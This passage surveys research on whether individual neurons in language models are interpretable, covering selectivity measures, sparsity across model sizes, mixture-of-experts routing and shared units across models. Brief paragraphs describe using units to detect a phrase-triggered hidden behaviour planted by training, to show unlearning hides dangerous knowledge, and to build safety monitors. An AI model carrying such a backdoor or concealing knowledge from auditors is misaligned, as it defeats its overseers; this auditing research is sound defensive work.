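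With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. This figure doesn't count the "John" unit, which responds to two unrelated topics but adds only one concept. Nor would it count a unit that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, because the unit never adds both at once. Many units could therefore still respond to several unrelated things. The figure suggests that such units may be less ambiguous in the model's computation than they seem to a person who reads their top examples.

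The figure also depends on the lens, because a second concept can't be counted if the lens fails to show it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions add enough noise to corrupt the J-lens's average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

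Shone and Dunlap also found that units' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This is evidence against the common objection that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, which would make a reading from one layer useless in the next. They confirmed another common objection, that facts are spread over many units, since they usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong. But those units generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a distributed fact can still consist of readable parts, much as the circuit for the capital of Texas contains units for "Texas" and for "capital".

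Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether units are good enough for practical safety work. They or an AI agent chose units by their top examples, descriptions and J-lens readings, without training anything on labelled data. The units generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a unit's output vector to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

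Researchers compared each unit before and after further training that had given a model a hidden behaviour, such as one triggered only by a certain phrase. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviour. Units also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor needs only enough interpretable units related to the behaviour, and a detector needs only one good unit, so none of these uses requires every unit to be selective.

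### More units per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It determined how many units a model has to keep for each token so that loss rises by no more than the same 2.9 percent.

In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of units grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose about 20-fold.

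| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers don't contradict the circuit of about 200 units for subject-verb agreement. That circuit only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms in simple sentences, while the 286,000 units have to preserve nearly everything that affects the next token. The numbers show that a full explanation of one prediction by a large dense model would involve an enormous number of units, even if each had a clear meaning. Despite the paper's title, they don't show that individual units are hard to understand.

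The 92.2 percent figure also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active units under their rule, not 7.8 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all active units together, the model needed 12 percent of them.

Units in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, but researchers measure this only on the tokens that the router sends to each expert. For example, a unit that responds to both brackets and Korean text will look like a clean bracket detector if the router sends its expert only code. To see how much this sorting contributes, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The units looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in these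 models comes from sorting the tokens. The team had not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, whose routing depends less on which token is being processed.

In normal use, a unit in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so its selectivity is arguably real as far as the model's behaviour goes. But the router and the unit produce that selectivity together, and the result wouldn't carry over to a dense model of the same size.

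*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026) suggests that averages over all units can hide two opposite trends. The researchers studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and counted shared units, the ones that match most closely between separately trained models. The number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared units, so the shared fraction falls by about 60 percent. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

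*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* measures a unit's selectivity by the excess kurtosis of the similarities between its output vector and the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary. Excess kurtosis is high when a unit strongly promotes or suppresses a few words and has little effect on the rest. It rose with model size for the shared units and stayed near zero for the others.

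To explain both trends, the researchers extended the idea of a limited capacity that features compete for. They rank the features by importance, with wᵣ for the importance of the feature of rank r, and let it fall as r^(−β). Each feature has a score sᵣ for how clearly it stands out from other features in its best unit. A network with N units then maximizes

Σᵣ wᵣ ln(1 + sᵣ), with Σᵣ sᵣ at most κN

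where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a blurred feature clearer helps more than further improving a clear one. The best allocation is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to rank r₀, and zero for the rest. Suppose β is 2 and r₀ is 10. The most important feature then has a score of 99, the fifth a score of 3 and the tenth a score of 0. A network with about four times as many units can raise r₀ to 20. The same three features now score 399, 15 and 3. If a unit needs a score of at least 3 to have a recognizable match in another model, the number of matches rises from five to ten while the number of units quadruples. Shared units become more numerous, rarer as a proportion, and cleaner.

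The best of these units are very selective. The researchers used one shared unit from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages, and it reached an F1 score of 0.98. A unit that also responded to JavaScript but had no match in other models scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random selection. Another model, trained further on the code that the shared unit had selected, predicted new JavaScript almost as well as a model trained on correctly labelled examples. The researchers tested only one shared unit in this way.

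The claim that most units belong to a growing polysemantic background is hard to reconcile with the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main function. Part of the conflict may come from the measures. Kurtosis compares a unit's output directly with the vocabulary, so it can miss a unit whose output makes sense only after later layers have processed it. Matching between models misses a selective unit if the other model divides the same property among several units. The models also differ. Qwen3's MLP units have gates and Pythia's do not, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gated units may let a model hold more features without making its activations less sparse. Nobody has yet settled the matter by applying both measures to the same units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* describes its own measures as proxies.

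### Agreement and dispute

Few of these researchers would now defend the view, common after 2023, that a language model's units are useless for understanding it. Even inneratom-ai, whose paper's title contradicts Cammarata's, credits Arora and colleagues with showing that circuits made of units can be both small and faithful. On the other side, Tigges and colleagues don't claim that every unit has one meaning, and Shone and Dunlap don't claim that one unit holds a fact.

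The main dispute is about what should count as one meaning. The "John" unit has two meanings when judged by the texts that activate it, but only one when judged by what it adds. Tigges and colleagues judge a unit by its connections to other components, which could give yet another answer. The texts matter most for predicting when a unit will be active, while the output matters more for predicting what happens when someone changes it. A percentage of selective units is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it will be used for.

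It is also unclear whether independent raters would arrive at anything like 90 percent. In November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test this. Another open question is whether any of the results apply to the strongest commercial models. In the reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters points out that these models' architectures are not public, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

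In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would concentrate on safety work that would be useful within 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved hard. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Readable units could still help with safety work, since detecting a harmful request or finding a hidden behaviour requires only some of them. A full explanation would also have to cover the polysemantic units and the many weak activations, which are the hardest to describe.
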